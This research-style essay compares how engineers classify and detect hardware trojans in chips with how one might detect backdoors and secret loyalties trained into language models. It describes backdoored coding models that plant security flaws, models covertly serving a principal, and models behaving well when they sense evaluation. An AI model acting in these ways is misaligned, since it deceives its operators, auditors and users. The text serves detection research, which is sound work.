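# What chip trojan classifications suggest about detecting secret loyalties in trained models

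## Chip trojans and secret loyalties: the background

A chip trojan, also known as a hardware trojan, is a deliberate, concealed and malicious change to a computer chip or its design. An artificial intelligence (AI) model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular party's interests. Hardware engineers have worked on detecting chip trojans since the 2000s, much longer than researchers have studied secret loyalties.

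Chip trojans and secret loyalties present a buyer with the same problem. Other people make the product, largely out of the buyer's sight, and even when it passes every ordinary test, the buyer does not know whether somebody added something to it along the way.

The US Department of Defense ran into this problem with chips. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a Defense Science Board advisory task force, described how American chip companies had contracted out fabrication, mostly to plants abroad, because new plants cost so much. The Department accounted for only one or two per cent of world demand, and keeping a government-owned plant near the state of the art was prohibitively expensive. The task force concluded that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering (taking a chip apart to reconstruct its design) could reliably detect an unwanted alteration. Most of the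 research on detection came later, so that conclusion is dated, but the industry still depends on plants abroad. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, reports that most design companies now own no factory and rely on offshore ones, especially for the most advanced chips.

Buyers of AI models are in a similar position. A company or government agency that deploys a language model has usually neither seen the training data nor watched the training. US agencies nevertheless use such models in intelligence analysis, software development and military operations (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*).

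Hardware engineers classify chip trojans by the stage at which they are inserted, the level of the design they alter, what activates them, what they do and where on the chip they are. They have built detection methods for many of these classes. The question is which of these distinctions also help to detect a secretly loyal model, and which don't apply because nobody designs a model's internals part by part, as engineers design a circuit.

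### How a chip is made

Chip design begins with a specification, in which customers, engineers and funders settle what the chip should do and its size, speed and power use. Designers then use software to turn the specification into a circuit. They rarely design every part themselves. Tested designs already exist for many common functions, and Rekhi and colleagues note that it is more practical to buy these blocks from other firms. The result is a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The netlist is then turned into a layout, the geometric plan of the chip.

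A fabrication plant, or foundry, makes a set of masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers. Engineers test whether each chip works as specified. Assemblers mount the good ones on circuit boards alongside other components. A different company, in a different country, may carry out each step.

On a clean chip, a person, or a design tool working from a person's specification, placed every gate for a purpose, and the netlist records each one. This matters a great deal for detection because it makes any extra gate an anomaly in principle, even if it is hard to find in practice.

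### Trigger, payload and trusted reference

A chip that encrypts data normally passes the data through an encryption block before sending them out. Someone could add a multiplexer, a small component that passes on one of two signals. The multiplexer would usually pass on the encrypted data, but when switched, it would let the data bypass the encryption block and leave the chip as plain text.

The trigger is the condition that flips the multiplexer, which might be a certain sequence of characters in the input, a temperature or the passing of a set amount of time. The payload is what the hidden circuit does once it is on, in this case sending plain text. The background section of *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) defines every trojan as a trigger plus a payload, which is a little too narrow. *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing*, a 2018 survey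 of detection methods by Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues, also allows for trojans that are always active. These have no trigger and act whenever the chip has power. One example would be a version of the encrypting chip that continuously leaked its key by radio.

To find a trojan, an examiner needs a trusted reference to compare the chip with. This is a chip, design or model known to be clean, often described as "golden" in hardware papers. Dupuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds, and the difference matters in practice.

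One kind is a physical chip that is free of trojans. Examiners need it when they compare side channels, the physical by-products of computation such as power use, delay or electromagnetic emission. Such a chip is extremely hard to obtain. Making sure that a chip is clean requires reverse-engineering it, which is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. The result also proves nothing about the other chips in the batch.

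The other kind is a set of correct outputs. The designer simulates the clean netlist, records the output for each test input and checks the finished chip against the record. This requires a clean design but not a clean chip, so it works if the foundry is the suspect. If the trojan was already in the design, the recorded outputs may come from an infected netlist, which would make the comparison worthless. Even with a clean design, comparing outputs exposes the encrypting chip only if one of the test inputs sets off the trigger.

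### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that produces text. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights determine how the model behaves, and a developer sets them by training rather than by hand.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes six stages in developing such a system. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from across the internet. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. One common method is fine-tuning,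 which trains the model further on a specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

After that, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, filters and web access, and release the system. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell access. Developers then update the model, often by fine-tuning it further. As with chips, different organisations sometimes carry out different stages, so a company may fine-tune a model that another organisation pretrained on data from a third party.

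A developer can list every weight in a model, much as a chipmaker can list every component in a netlist, but the likeness ends there. Nobody wrote down what each weight is for, and in general nobody knows. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with ordinary software, where programmers write explicit instructions and security tools can flag a malicious edit. Poisoned training examples become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace. Some cruder forms of tampering are easier to catch. If an attacker swaps the finished weights for others, a checksum (a short number computed from the file) will no longer match. But a matching checksum shows only that these are the weights the training produced, not whether someone corrupted the training.

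### Backdoors, secret loyalties and their neighbours

The closest counterpart to a triggered chip trojan is a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to produce a particular behaviour in response to a trigger. One example in Banerjee and Aarne is a coding model that introduces subtle security flaws when context suggests it is working on US government software. The attacker chose both the trigger (signs of government work) and the payload (the security flaws) during training.

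A secret loyalty can leave more decisions to the model than a backdoor does. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker specifies the goal of advancing a principal's interests, and the model works out what would serve that goal in each situation. The principal could be a government, a company or an individual executive. A model loyal to a company might recommend the company's product to one user and leave a damaging fact out of a summary for another, even if no training example showed either act. A secret loyalty also requires more capability than a backdoor, because the model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice an opportunity and judge whether acting on it is too risky.

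Definitions of secret loyalties vary in scope. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a specific trigger, and they judge that the models of early 2026 were not yet capable of this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a wider definition that covers any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Researchers have already trained working examples of such models. The wider definition is better suited to a comparison with chips, because loyalties differ in how many situations trigger them and in how far the model chooses its own actions. A loyalty that waits for a password and then performs one fixed action is hardly distinguishable from a backdoor, while one that many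 situations trigger and that leaves the choice of action to the model has little of a chip trojan's structure.

Accidental bias is the first of two neighbouring cases that fall outside the definition. A model trained on text from the internet can pick up a slant towards a country, a party or a firm without anyone having wanted it. A secret loyalty is intentional, but a model's output does not show whether a slant was intended. In July 2025 the model Grok 4 turned out to consult the stated views of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built it, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of the model's information about its own origins. If that account is right, this was not a secret loyalty, but users would have seen much the same behaviour if it had been one. Questioning a model can therefore establish at most that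 it favours someone, and an examiner needs evidence about the training to learn whether anybody intended that.

The other concept close to a secret loyalty is a disclosed instruction. A shop may tell its chatbot to recommend the shop's own goods, and a developer may publish a document on how its model should behave that includes some preference for the developer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* classes these as overt loyalties and leaves them to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny, which can work because people know what to object to. The same distinction applies in hardware, where a port that lets engineers read a chip's internal data is a feature if it is documented but may be a trojan if it is not.

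### Why ordinary tests miss both

Factory tests check chips for accidental manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire. Engineers commonly model such a defect as a "stuck-at" fault, in which a signal stays at 0 or 1 regardless of what the rest of the circuit does. To find a signal stuck at 1, they apply inputs that should set it to 0 and check whether the output is wrong.

Dupuis and colleagues use a single AND gate to show what this procedure misses. The gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only when both are 1. Three of the four possible input pairs, (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), expose every stuck-at fault on the gate. The fourth pair, (0,0), exposes no further faults, so the test may never produce it. A trojan triggered by (0,0) would then stay dormant through a test that covered 100 per cent of the faults. That percentage is measured against a list of natural faults, which does not include trojans.

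Lengthening the list helps engineers only a little. A circuit with 100 signals has 200 single stuck-at faults, two per signal. But a trigger can depend on several signals at once, and the same 100 signals allow more than four million combinations of two, three or four, even before counting the values the signals must take. The attacker also picks the combination. Rekhi and colleagues regard a malicious designer as the most dangerous adversary because a person who knows the circuit from the inside can choose a condition that almost never occurs. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) still starts from this difficulty, describing inserted circuits that stay inactive through ordinary production tests and activate only under a rare internal condition.

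A trojan can also evade testing without a rare trigger. Engineers test whether a chip does everything its specification requires, but much less often whether it does anything else. An always-on trojan that leaks a key by radio but leaves every output correct will pass a comparison of outputs on any input.

Tests of language models have the same blind spot, and their results are less reliable to begin with. Developers check for failings they expect, such as wrong answers, dangerous advice or a known political slant. A consistent slant is fairly easy to find, because an evaluator can ask about the same topics repeatedly. A backdoor is harder to find, because it can stay inactive during evaluation, as a chip trojan with a trigger does. Test results are an uncertain guide even for models that nobody has tampered with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to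 mean that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which would help a model with a secret loyalty behave well during tests.

Chip testers who have a clean design can usually compute the one correct output for any input and compare it with the chip's output. Testing a model for secret loyalties is also harder because a prompt can have several acceptable answers. If a user asks which supplier to choose, for example, the answer that favours the principal may be one of them.

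## The 2010 classification of chip trojans

Engineers have a list of known faults to test for, but they have no such list for trojans, because the attacker decides what to build. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot". Researchers have instead tried to classify the trojans an attacker could build, so that they can test detection methods on known kinds.

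Xiaoxiao Wang, Mohammad Tehranipoor and Jim Plusquellic published an early classification in 2008. Its purpose, according to Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study commissioned by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, was to help researchers evaluate detection methods properly. It described each trojan by three characteristics:

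- Physical characteristics cover the trojan's size, how widely its parts are spread over the chip, whether the attacker had to rearrange the layout, and whether the attacker added or removed gates or only altered existing ones.
- Activation characteristics separate trojans that respond to an outside signal, received through an antenna or sensor, from those that depend on the chip's internal state or are always on.
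- Action characteristics separate trojans that transmit information, those that change what the chip does, and those that change properties such as its speed or power use.

In 2010 Ramesh Karri, Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Kurt Rosenfeld and Tehranipoor objected that the existing classifications, including this one, assumed that attackers insert trojans only at fabrication. The assumption reflected how people used the term. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni recount in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that "hardware trojan" originally meant a change made by an untrustworthy foundry, and only later came to include changes by dishonest designers, suppliers of ready-made blocks and design software.

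The difference matters for detection because a dishonest designer can corrupt the design that would otherwise serve as the trusted reference. Polian and colleagues describe demonstrations of this kind of attack, including one in which researchers altered the circuit that relays temperature readings in a nuclear reactor's fuel-rod control, making the reactor unstable despite its failsafe mechanisms.

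### The five attributes

Karri and colleagues therefore made the point of insertion an attribute of its own, alongside four others.

| Attribute | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | When the attacker makes the change | Specification; design; fabrication; testing; assembly and packaging |
| Abstraction level | Which description of the chip the attacker alters | System; development environment; register-transfer; gate; transistor; physical |
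| Activation mechanism | What switches the trojan on | Always on; triggered internally, by time or a physical condition; triggered externally, by user input or another component's output |
| Effect | What the trojan does | Change of function; lower performance; information leak; denial of service |
| Location | Which part of the hardware contains it | Processor; memory; input/output; power supply; clock grid |

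An attacker can insert a trojan as early as the specification phase, before anyone has designed a circuit, by changing a requirement such as the chip's timing. Polian and colleagues consider such a trojan almost impossible to detect, because every later check compares the chip with the corrupted specification. At fabrication, an attacker can alter the masks or the chemical composition of the materials, for example to make the power supply wear out early. The classification includes the testing phase mainly because a dishonest tester can choose test inputs that leave an existing trojan dormant. At assembly, an unshielded wire on the circuit board can leak signals even if every chip on the board is free of trojans.

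The abstraction level is distinct from the phase, since engineers describe the same chip in several ways during the design phase alone, each more detailed than the last. An attacker can alter any of these descriptions. The system level covers modules and the protocols between them. At the register-transfer level, engineers write code that describes how data move between small stores called registers. An attacker might change this code to make a counter advance in steps of two, so that the chip performs only half the rounds of its encryption. The gate level describes the individual gates, and the transistor level describes the transistors that make up each gate. An attacker can slow a signal down by making a transistor narrower. The physical level fixes the dimensions and positions of all parts, including the width of each wire. The development environment is also listed as a level, although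 it is the design software rather than a description of the chip. This software can insert a trojan or conceal one from the designer.

A time-based trigger can be a counter that sets off the payload at a predetermined moment. A physical-condition trigger might respond to a chip temperature above 55°C. User-input triggers include switches and typed phrases, while a component-output trigger responds to data from a connected device. Once triggered, a trojan may stay active or go dormant again.

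The four effects range from subtle to drastic. A trojan that changes the chip's function might make an error detector accept data it should reject. One that lowers performance might drain a battery by wasting power. One that leaks information can send it through an ordinary port or a side channel such as heat or radio emission. One that denies service, for example by making a processor stop responding to one of its peripherals, can do so temporarily or permanently.

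Most of the location categories are self-explanatory. The clock grid is the network of wires that distributes the timing signal, and a trojan there can delay or freeze the signal for part of the chip. A single trojan may be spread over several locations.

### The multiplexer, attribute by attribute

The encrypting chip described earlier had an added multiplexer that let data bypass the encryption block. Suppose a dishonest designer added the multiplexer in the register-transfer code and chose a typed phrase as the trigger. The insertion phase is then design, the abstraction level register-transfer, the activation external through user input, and the effect an information leak. The location is input/output, because the multiplexer controls what leaves the chip.

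If the foundry adds the same multiplexer instead, the phase becomes fabrication and the level becomes transistor or physical. Activation, effect and location stay the same, and a user of the chip would notice no difference. An examiner would, because reading the designer's code could expose the first version but not the foundry's, which doesn't appear in that code.

Two of the labels are open to dispute. Shakya and colleagues give bypassing encryption as an example of a changed function, although the result is a leak. The location could also be the processor, since the multiplexer sits between the encryption block and the output. Two examiners who disagreed about the location would start with different tests, because Karri and colleagues recommended checking the input/output unit's code for changes to its protocol when a leak of this kind is in that unit, but analysing side channels when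 it is in the processor.

### Coverage and resolution

Karri and colleagues set two requirements for a classification. Every trojan must fit somewhere in it (coverage), and it must separate trojans that differ significantly in their capabilities or in the countermeasures they require (resolution).

They checked both against 56 trojans, 38 from a 2008 student competition and 18 from earlier research. All 56 fitted, and they fell into 17 classes, each a particular combination of the five attributes. Going by the counts for each class, 37 of the trojans entered at the design phase, 18 at fabrication and one at specification. Nearly a third of the sample, 18 trojans, were always on and so had no trigger.

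This was a fairly easy test of coverage. The competitors received the code of an encryption device and a programmable board to run it on, so they could hardly tamper with fabrication. The rules also called for trojans that leaked a key, leaked plain text or denied service. The mix of trojans in the sample therefore reflects the competition's rules more than the habits of real attackers.

There was no sample of real attacks to use instead, and there still isn't. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, notes that no real chip trojan attack has been reported, so research in the field rests on assumptions. Sisejkovic and colleagues also know of no confirmed case, though they point out that a company that found an infected chip might keep quiet to protect its business. The evidence that the classification covers chip trojans therefore comes only from trojans that researchers and students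 have thought of.

The classification can point to trojans that nobody has built. Its five attributes can be combined in 3,000 ways, many of them meaningless. Karri and colleagues picked out 12 unobserved classes that they considered possible. One was a trojan added at assembly that leaks information through the input/output unit when a connected component triggers it. Although no example was known, they proposed complete verification of the interface protocols as a countermeasure.

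Resolution is the more useful requirement for an examiner, because it ties classes to countermeasures. If two trojans in one class needed different tests, an examiner who knew the class still wouldn't know which test to run. Karri and colleagues named a test for nearly every observed class. They named exhaustive memory testing for a trojan in memory that changes the chip's function. For one in the clock grid, they suggested shifting the clock signals and watching how the chip responded. All four fabrication classes shared a single method, checking the chip's power and delay characteristics. However, they assigned these methods by argument and reported no trials of how well each one worked on its class.

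### What Trust-Hub added

The competition entries went into Trust-Hub, an online collection of trojans for research. It now provides benchmarks, which are sample circuits containing a known trojan. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* keeps the five attributes of the 2010 scheme but replaces "transistor" with "layout" among the abstraction levels. It also adds a sixth attribute, physical characteristics, which largely restores what the 2008 scheme recorded and the 2010 scheme dropped.

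The sixth attribute has four parts, including size, distribution and structure. Size is the number of transistors or gates that the attacker added or removed. Distribution is how tightly the trojan's parts are packed together. Structure is whether the attacker had to change the original layout to make room for the trojan.

The fourth part, type, separates functional trojans, in which the attacker adds or removes transistors or gates, from parametric ones, in which the attacker only changes the properties of existing parts. One parametric benchmark is a single widened wire that causes interference between signals. An examiner who checked a netlist for extra gates would not find it. The multiplexer is a small functional trojan. Its distribution and structure depend on where the attacker places the parts and whether the layout has enough empty space for them.

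Trust-Hub's benchmarks cover the classification unevenly. Shakya and colleagues sorted 88 of them and found 80 from the design phase, eight from fabrication and none from the other three phases. Triggered trojans outnumbered always-on ones by 79 to 11, and no benchmark had its trojan in memory. A detector that does well on these benchmarks has therefore been tested mostly on triggered trojans inserted during design. Some benchmarks have more than one effect, so the 88 have 96 effects in total.

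The quality of the benchmarks is another problem. Krieg examined 83 of them and checked whether each trojan worked as specified, did harm that an attacker could deliberately trigger, stayed hidden from the people checking the design, and was still present after software turned the code into a circuit. Only three met all four conditions. In one of the failures, the infected version of an encryption circuit came with five extra files, which a buyer could notice immediately. The standard is strict, because a single fault disqualifies a benchmark. A circuit with telltale files may still be useful for testing a method that looks only at gates. But the result means that a method's success on Trust-Hub is weak evidence that it would succeed against a careful attacker.

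Krieg left out the parametric benchmarks because they have no clean versions for comparison, and found no published experiment that had used them. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* reports that many benchmarks are variants of one another, which can make a detector seem better at recognising unfamiliar trojans than it is.

### Later classifications

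Some later papers use fewer distinctions. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* classifies triggers and payloads as digital or analogue. A digital trigger responds to logic values in the circuit, while an analogue one responds to conditions such as temperature or ageing. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a method for locating trojans in register-transfer code, sorts them by the same four effects as the 2010 scheme. The aim is to detect both whether a trojan is present and what kind of damage it would do.

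By contrast, *Systematic Analysis and Methodologies for Hardware Security* (Moein, 2015) lists 33 attributes in eight categories. Most of the attributes come from the earlier schemes. One addition is the logic type, which separates triggers that need certain values at one moment from those that need a sequence of events.

Moein's main interest was in how the attributes depend on one another. He arranged them in a 33-by-33 matrix, R, in which the entry r(i, j) is 1 if attribute i can lead to attribute j, and 0 otherwise. The attributes form four levels, and links run only within a level or to the next one:

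insertion phase → abstraction level → properties (such as effect and activation) → location

The sum of a column shows how many attributes can lead to a given attribute, and the sum of a row shows how many a given attribute can lead to. An investigator who knows some of a trojan's attributes can follow the links to work out what the missing ones could be, including the phases at which someone might have inserted the trojan. The answer depends on the accuracy of the ones and zeros, which record the links Moein judged possible and don't measure how likely each one is.

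A follow-up paper, *Hardware Trojan Identification and Detection* (Moein, Gebali and colleagues, 2017), observes that most detection techniques depend on specific attributes of the trojan. A detailed list of attributes can therefore help a defender see which trojans a technique would miss.

Sisejkovic and colleagues are less convinced that longer lists help. They complain that descriptive classifications keep adding features without showing how to defend against any class. This is a little unfair to the 2010 scheme, which does include countermeasures. But these were chosen class by class, and there is no general rule for choosing a defence based on a trojan's attributes.

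Sisejkovic and colleagues favour an alternative that classifies trojans only by whether the attacker had to reverse-engineer the design. A Class-1 trojan requires some understanding of the chip, which lets the attacker control when the trojan acts and what it does. A Class-2 trojan requires none, but its effects are unpredictable and it may never activate. The multiplexer belongs to Class 1, because whoever adds it must know where the encrypted data leave the encryption block. Defenders can therefore deter Class-1 trojans by making a design harder to understand, but this does nothing against Class-2 trojans.

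The same study scores the effort and impact of inserting a Class-1 trojan at each point in the supply chain:

E = κ / τ and I = τ × δ

Here κ is the difficulty of understanding the design, from 1 for register-transfer code to 5 for a finished device. The value of τ is 1 in a trusted environment and 2 in an untrusted one, and δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 if not. An outside design house that works on register-transfer code scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact. A foundry that alters the layout scores 1.5 and 4, and a dishonest employee of the design's owner who alters the code scores 1 and 2. The paper concludes that research should concentrate on outside design houses and foundries.

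The scores help set priorities, but they are assigned ranks rather than measurements, so an effort of 1.5 is not three times an effort of 0.5. The impact score also does not depend on the payload. A trojan that leaks every key would get the same impact score as one that slightly shortens battery life if the same person inserted both at the same point.

### The missing beneficiary

None of the five attributes in the 2010 classification records whom a trojan serves, and neither does Trust-Hub's sixth. The multiplexer would be in the same class whether it served a foreign intelligence service, a commercial rival or a thief. The insertion phase narrows down who could have added it, but that person may have been working for someone else. Shakya and colleagues come closest by listing seven attack models that cover every combination of untrusted block supplier, chip developer and foundry. These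 models also identify who might insert a trojan, but not who would gain from it.

Hardware researchers consider the beneficiary when they judge how likely an attack is. Polian and colleagues discuss a chip that disables a piece of military equipment if someone moves the equipment from its permitted location. The foundry that makes the chip could remove this protection, but would gain nothing by doing so. An illegitimate buyer of the equipment would gain, but is very unlikely to know which foundry to bribe. Polian and colleagues conclude that this scenario is closer to a conspiracy theory than a realistic threat.

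The omission matters little for detecting chip trojans. The payload is built into the circuit, so an examiner who finds an unexplained path around an encryption block can reject the chip without knowing who wanted it there. A secret loyalty is defined partly by its principal, and the model may choose for itself how to serve that principal. Without some idea of who the principal might be, an examiner has little idea which answers to suspect.

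## Chip detection methods for rare triggers

Simple arithmetic shows how well a rare trigger can hide a trojan from testing. Suppose a trigger requires four signals inside the chip to take particular values at the same moment, and each signal does so on 1 per cent of random inputs. If the signals are independent, the probability that all four coincide is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

so the trigger fires once in 100 million random inputs on average. The chance that a million random tests set it off at least once is

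1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. A tester would need about 69 million tests for an even chance.

A trigger that needs fewer signals is much easier to set off by chance. If it needed only two, it would fire once in 10,000 inputs, and a million random tests would set it off about 100 times. In real circuits the signals are often not independent, because they depend on some of the same inputs. The probability of a given combination may be much higher or lower than the product of the signals' individual probabilities, and some combinations can never occur.

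A test can fire the trigger and still miss the trojan. The payload changes a signal inside the chip, and a tester who watches only the outputs won't notice unless the change reaches one of them.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

*MERO* ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, proposed choosing tests that make each rare signal take its rare value many times. This raises the chance that several signals will take their rare values at the same time. The method avoids listing every possible trojan, since even a circuit of 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals.

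The method needs a clean netlist. A program simulates the circuit on a large set of random inputs and lists the signals that seldom take one of their two values. It ranks the inputs by how many of these signals they bring to their rare values. Then it takes each input in turn, best first, flips one bit at a time, and keeps any flip that brings more signals to their rare values. The improved input joins the test set if it produces the rare value of a signal that has not yet taken that value N times. The program stops when every rare signal has reached at least N, which Chakraborty and colleagues mostly set at 1,000.

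They also estimated how often such a test set would fire a trigger. Let p₁ be the probability that the first of the trigger's q signals takes its rare value. About N/p₁ random tests are then needed for that signal to do so N times. If the signals are independent, the expected number of times the trigger fires is

S = c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

where c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. S grows in proportion to N but shrinks with every signal the attacker adds. With N = 1,000, c = 1 and four signals at 20 per cent each, S is 8. With four signals at 1 per cent, it is only 0.001. MERO may do better than this, because it favours inputs that bring many signals to their rare values at once, but very rare triggers remain a problem.

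Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method in simulation on eight standard circuits with up to 6,500 signals. They sampled up to 100,000 random trojans for each circuit and used a commercial tool to discard those whose triggers could never fire. The table gives the averages.

| Test set | Two-signal triggers fired | Two-signal trojans caught | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal trojans caught |
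|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for manufacturing defects | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random tests | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO (about 14,500 tests) | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO caught about 10 percentage points more of the four-signal trojans than random testing did, with 85 per cent fewer tests. But the whole of the average gain came from two of the eight circuits, where MERO raised the share caught from 30 to 90 per cent and from 38 to 68 per cent. On three of the other six, the random tests caught more trojans. The shorter test set is therefore the more dependable benefit.

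The random tests did so well partly because the study defined "rare" loosely, counting any signal that took its less common value on up to 20 per cent of inputs. Four independent signals at that limit would all take their rare values together about once in 625 inputs, compared with once in 100 million in the example above. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how well random tests would find the hardest triggers.

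MERO had a clearer advantage on trojans whose triggers have to occur repeatedly before the payload starts. Chakraborty and colleagues added 32-state counters to three of the larger circuits. MERO caught 88 per cent of these trojans on average, while random tests caught 78 per cent.

MERO rarely raises a false alarm, because the tester compares the chip's outputs with those of the clean netlist. A mismatch means something is wrong with the chip, though it may be a manufacturing defect rather than a trojan. MERO can also find trojans of only a few gates, which are hard to detect by measuring side channels. But it works only if the design itself is clean.

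### Searching the design for idle logic

When the design itself is suspect, an examiner has its netlist but no clean one to compare it with. A trojan that fired during testing would probably have been noticed, so the examiner can look for logic that had no effect on the test results.

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method of this kind, unused circuit identification (UCI). It is meant to catch trojans inserted by a dishonest designer or by the supplier of a ready-made block, and it assumes that a separate, honest group of engineers tests the design.

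UCI lists every pair of signals in which data flow from one to the other, simulates the design on the engineers' tests and removes a pair as soon as its two values differ. If a pair remains after all the tests, a plain wire could replace the logic between the two signals without changing any test result. Hicks and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of flagging every line of design code that never runs during testing, because an attacker can write a trojan so that every line runs in the tests but the harmful combination never occurs.

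In the encrypting chip, for example, the multiplexer's output always equals the encrypted data entering it as long as nobody fires the trigger. UCI therefore keeps this pair of signals and flags the multiplexer.

UCI also flags clean logic that the tests don't use, such as a circuit for handling an unusual error. Hicks and colleagues expected this and designed BlueChip to tolerate it. BlueChip disconnects the flagged logic and adds a circuit that detects when the chip would have used it. Software then carries out the affected instruction in another way, so a wrongly flagged part slows the processor but should not stop it working. In a trial with three trojans in an open-source processor, BlueChip blocked all three attacks. The processor could continue after two of them but got stuck in a loop after the third.

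FANCI, a 2013 method by Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan, estimates how often changing one input to a piece of logic would change the result, and flags inputs that almost never affect it. The trigger of a well-hidden trojan is such an input. FANCI needs neither a clean reference nor a test suite, but it can also flag harmless inputs, because clean circuits contain some that seldom affect the result.

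*Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, by Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra, reports that FANCI wrongly flags about 1 to 8 per cent of a circuit's signals. In a graphics controller with 70,162 gates, it flagged 701 clean gates, while the trojan had only five. FANCI flags some gates even in a circuit with no trojan, so a list of flagged gates does not show that a trojan is present. Ranking the gates by suspiciousness may not help much either, since in one infected circuit none of the top 20 belonged to the trojan.

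Checking 700 gates by hand is tedious but possible, because a designer can explain what each clean gate is for. Nobody could check 700 suspicious weights in a language model this way.

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) looks for the inputs that a trojan uses as its trigger. Its aim resembles that of trigger inversion, in which researchers try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from a neural network. The method starts from the observation that a trojan that leaves all the chip's normal functions intact must use at least one input that those functions do not need. If it used only the inputs they need, it would have to give a wrong result for some values of those inputs, and thorough testing should find the error.

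VeriTrust records which combinations of inputs to each piece of logic occurred during testing. It treats the output for all other combinations as free to take any value, then checks whether any input has become unnecessary. In the encrypting chip, the trigger is never on during testing, so VeriTrust can treat the output as the encrypted data whether the trigger is on or off. That makes the trigger input unnecessary, so VeriTrust flags the signal that input controls.

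If the tests are incomplete, some normal inputs also look redundant, so more tests reduce false flags, as with UCI. Zhang and colleagues report that VeriTrust's final list of suspects was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude, and an engineer must still review it.

Zhang and colleagues compared VeriTrust with UCI on 33 trojans, using an open-source chip design and the 17 test programs that came with it. A trojan counted as detected if the method flagged any part of it as suspicious. VeriTrust detected all 33 and UCI detected 19. The comparison favoured VeriTrust, because the trojans included several published designs already known to escape UCI.

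VeriTrust made the tests take about 35 per cent longer. Its guarantee holds only if the engineers notice every trojan that fires during testing. It also cannot find always-on trojans, such as a few extra gates that slow a signal, because they have no trigger input.

### Formal verification

The methods described so far depend on tests or on estimates of what matters in a circuit. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every input, so a rare trigger would give the attacker no advantage.

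Farahmandi and colleagues do this with algebra. They write each signal as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and each gate as a polynomial, such as xy for an AND gate with inputs x and y, or 1 − x for a NOT gate with input x. They then substitute these polynomials into the specification. If everything cancels to zero, that part of the circuit is correct; otherwise, it is suspect.

The multiplexer again makes a convenient example. Let z be a bit leaving the chip, e the encrypted bit, p the plain bit and t the trigger. The specification requires z = e, or z − e = 0. The multiplexer computes

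z = e(1 − t) + pt

Substituting this into z − e leaves t(p − e), which is nonzero when the trigger is on and the plain bit differs from the encrypted one. This reveals both the fault and the conditions that cause it without a test that fires the trigger.

In trials on seven Trust-Hub circuits, the method flagged every gate of every trojan and at most 17 clean gates per circuit. It took 39 seconds on the largest, the graphics controller. A commercial program for comparing designs flagged from 38 to 2,638 clean gates on the six smaller circuits and missed the trojan in the largest.

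This method raises few false flags, but the examiner needs a complete and trustworthy specification. In the example, the specification had to state that the output always equals the encrypted bit. If it had said only that the chip must be able to encrypt data, a second path for plain text would not have contradicted it.

Farahmandi and colleagues used a clean earlier version of the same design as their specification. A company that sends its own design to an outside firm for further processing has such a version to check the result against, but it usually has none for a block it bought ready-made. Zhang and colleagues add that formal methods often cannot cope with large circuits. A proof that every output is correct would also miss a trojan that leaks a key by radio.

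One alternative is to prove something narrower. *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking* (Hu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that tracks how information moves through a circuit's gates and can prove that a trojan breaches confidentiality or integrity without activating it. For the encrypting chip, an examiner could check that plain text never reaches the output. This requires much less than a full specification, but it finds only violations of rules that somebody thought to write down.

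### Testing a processor without its design

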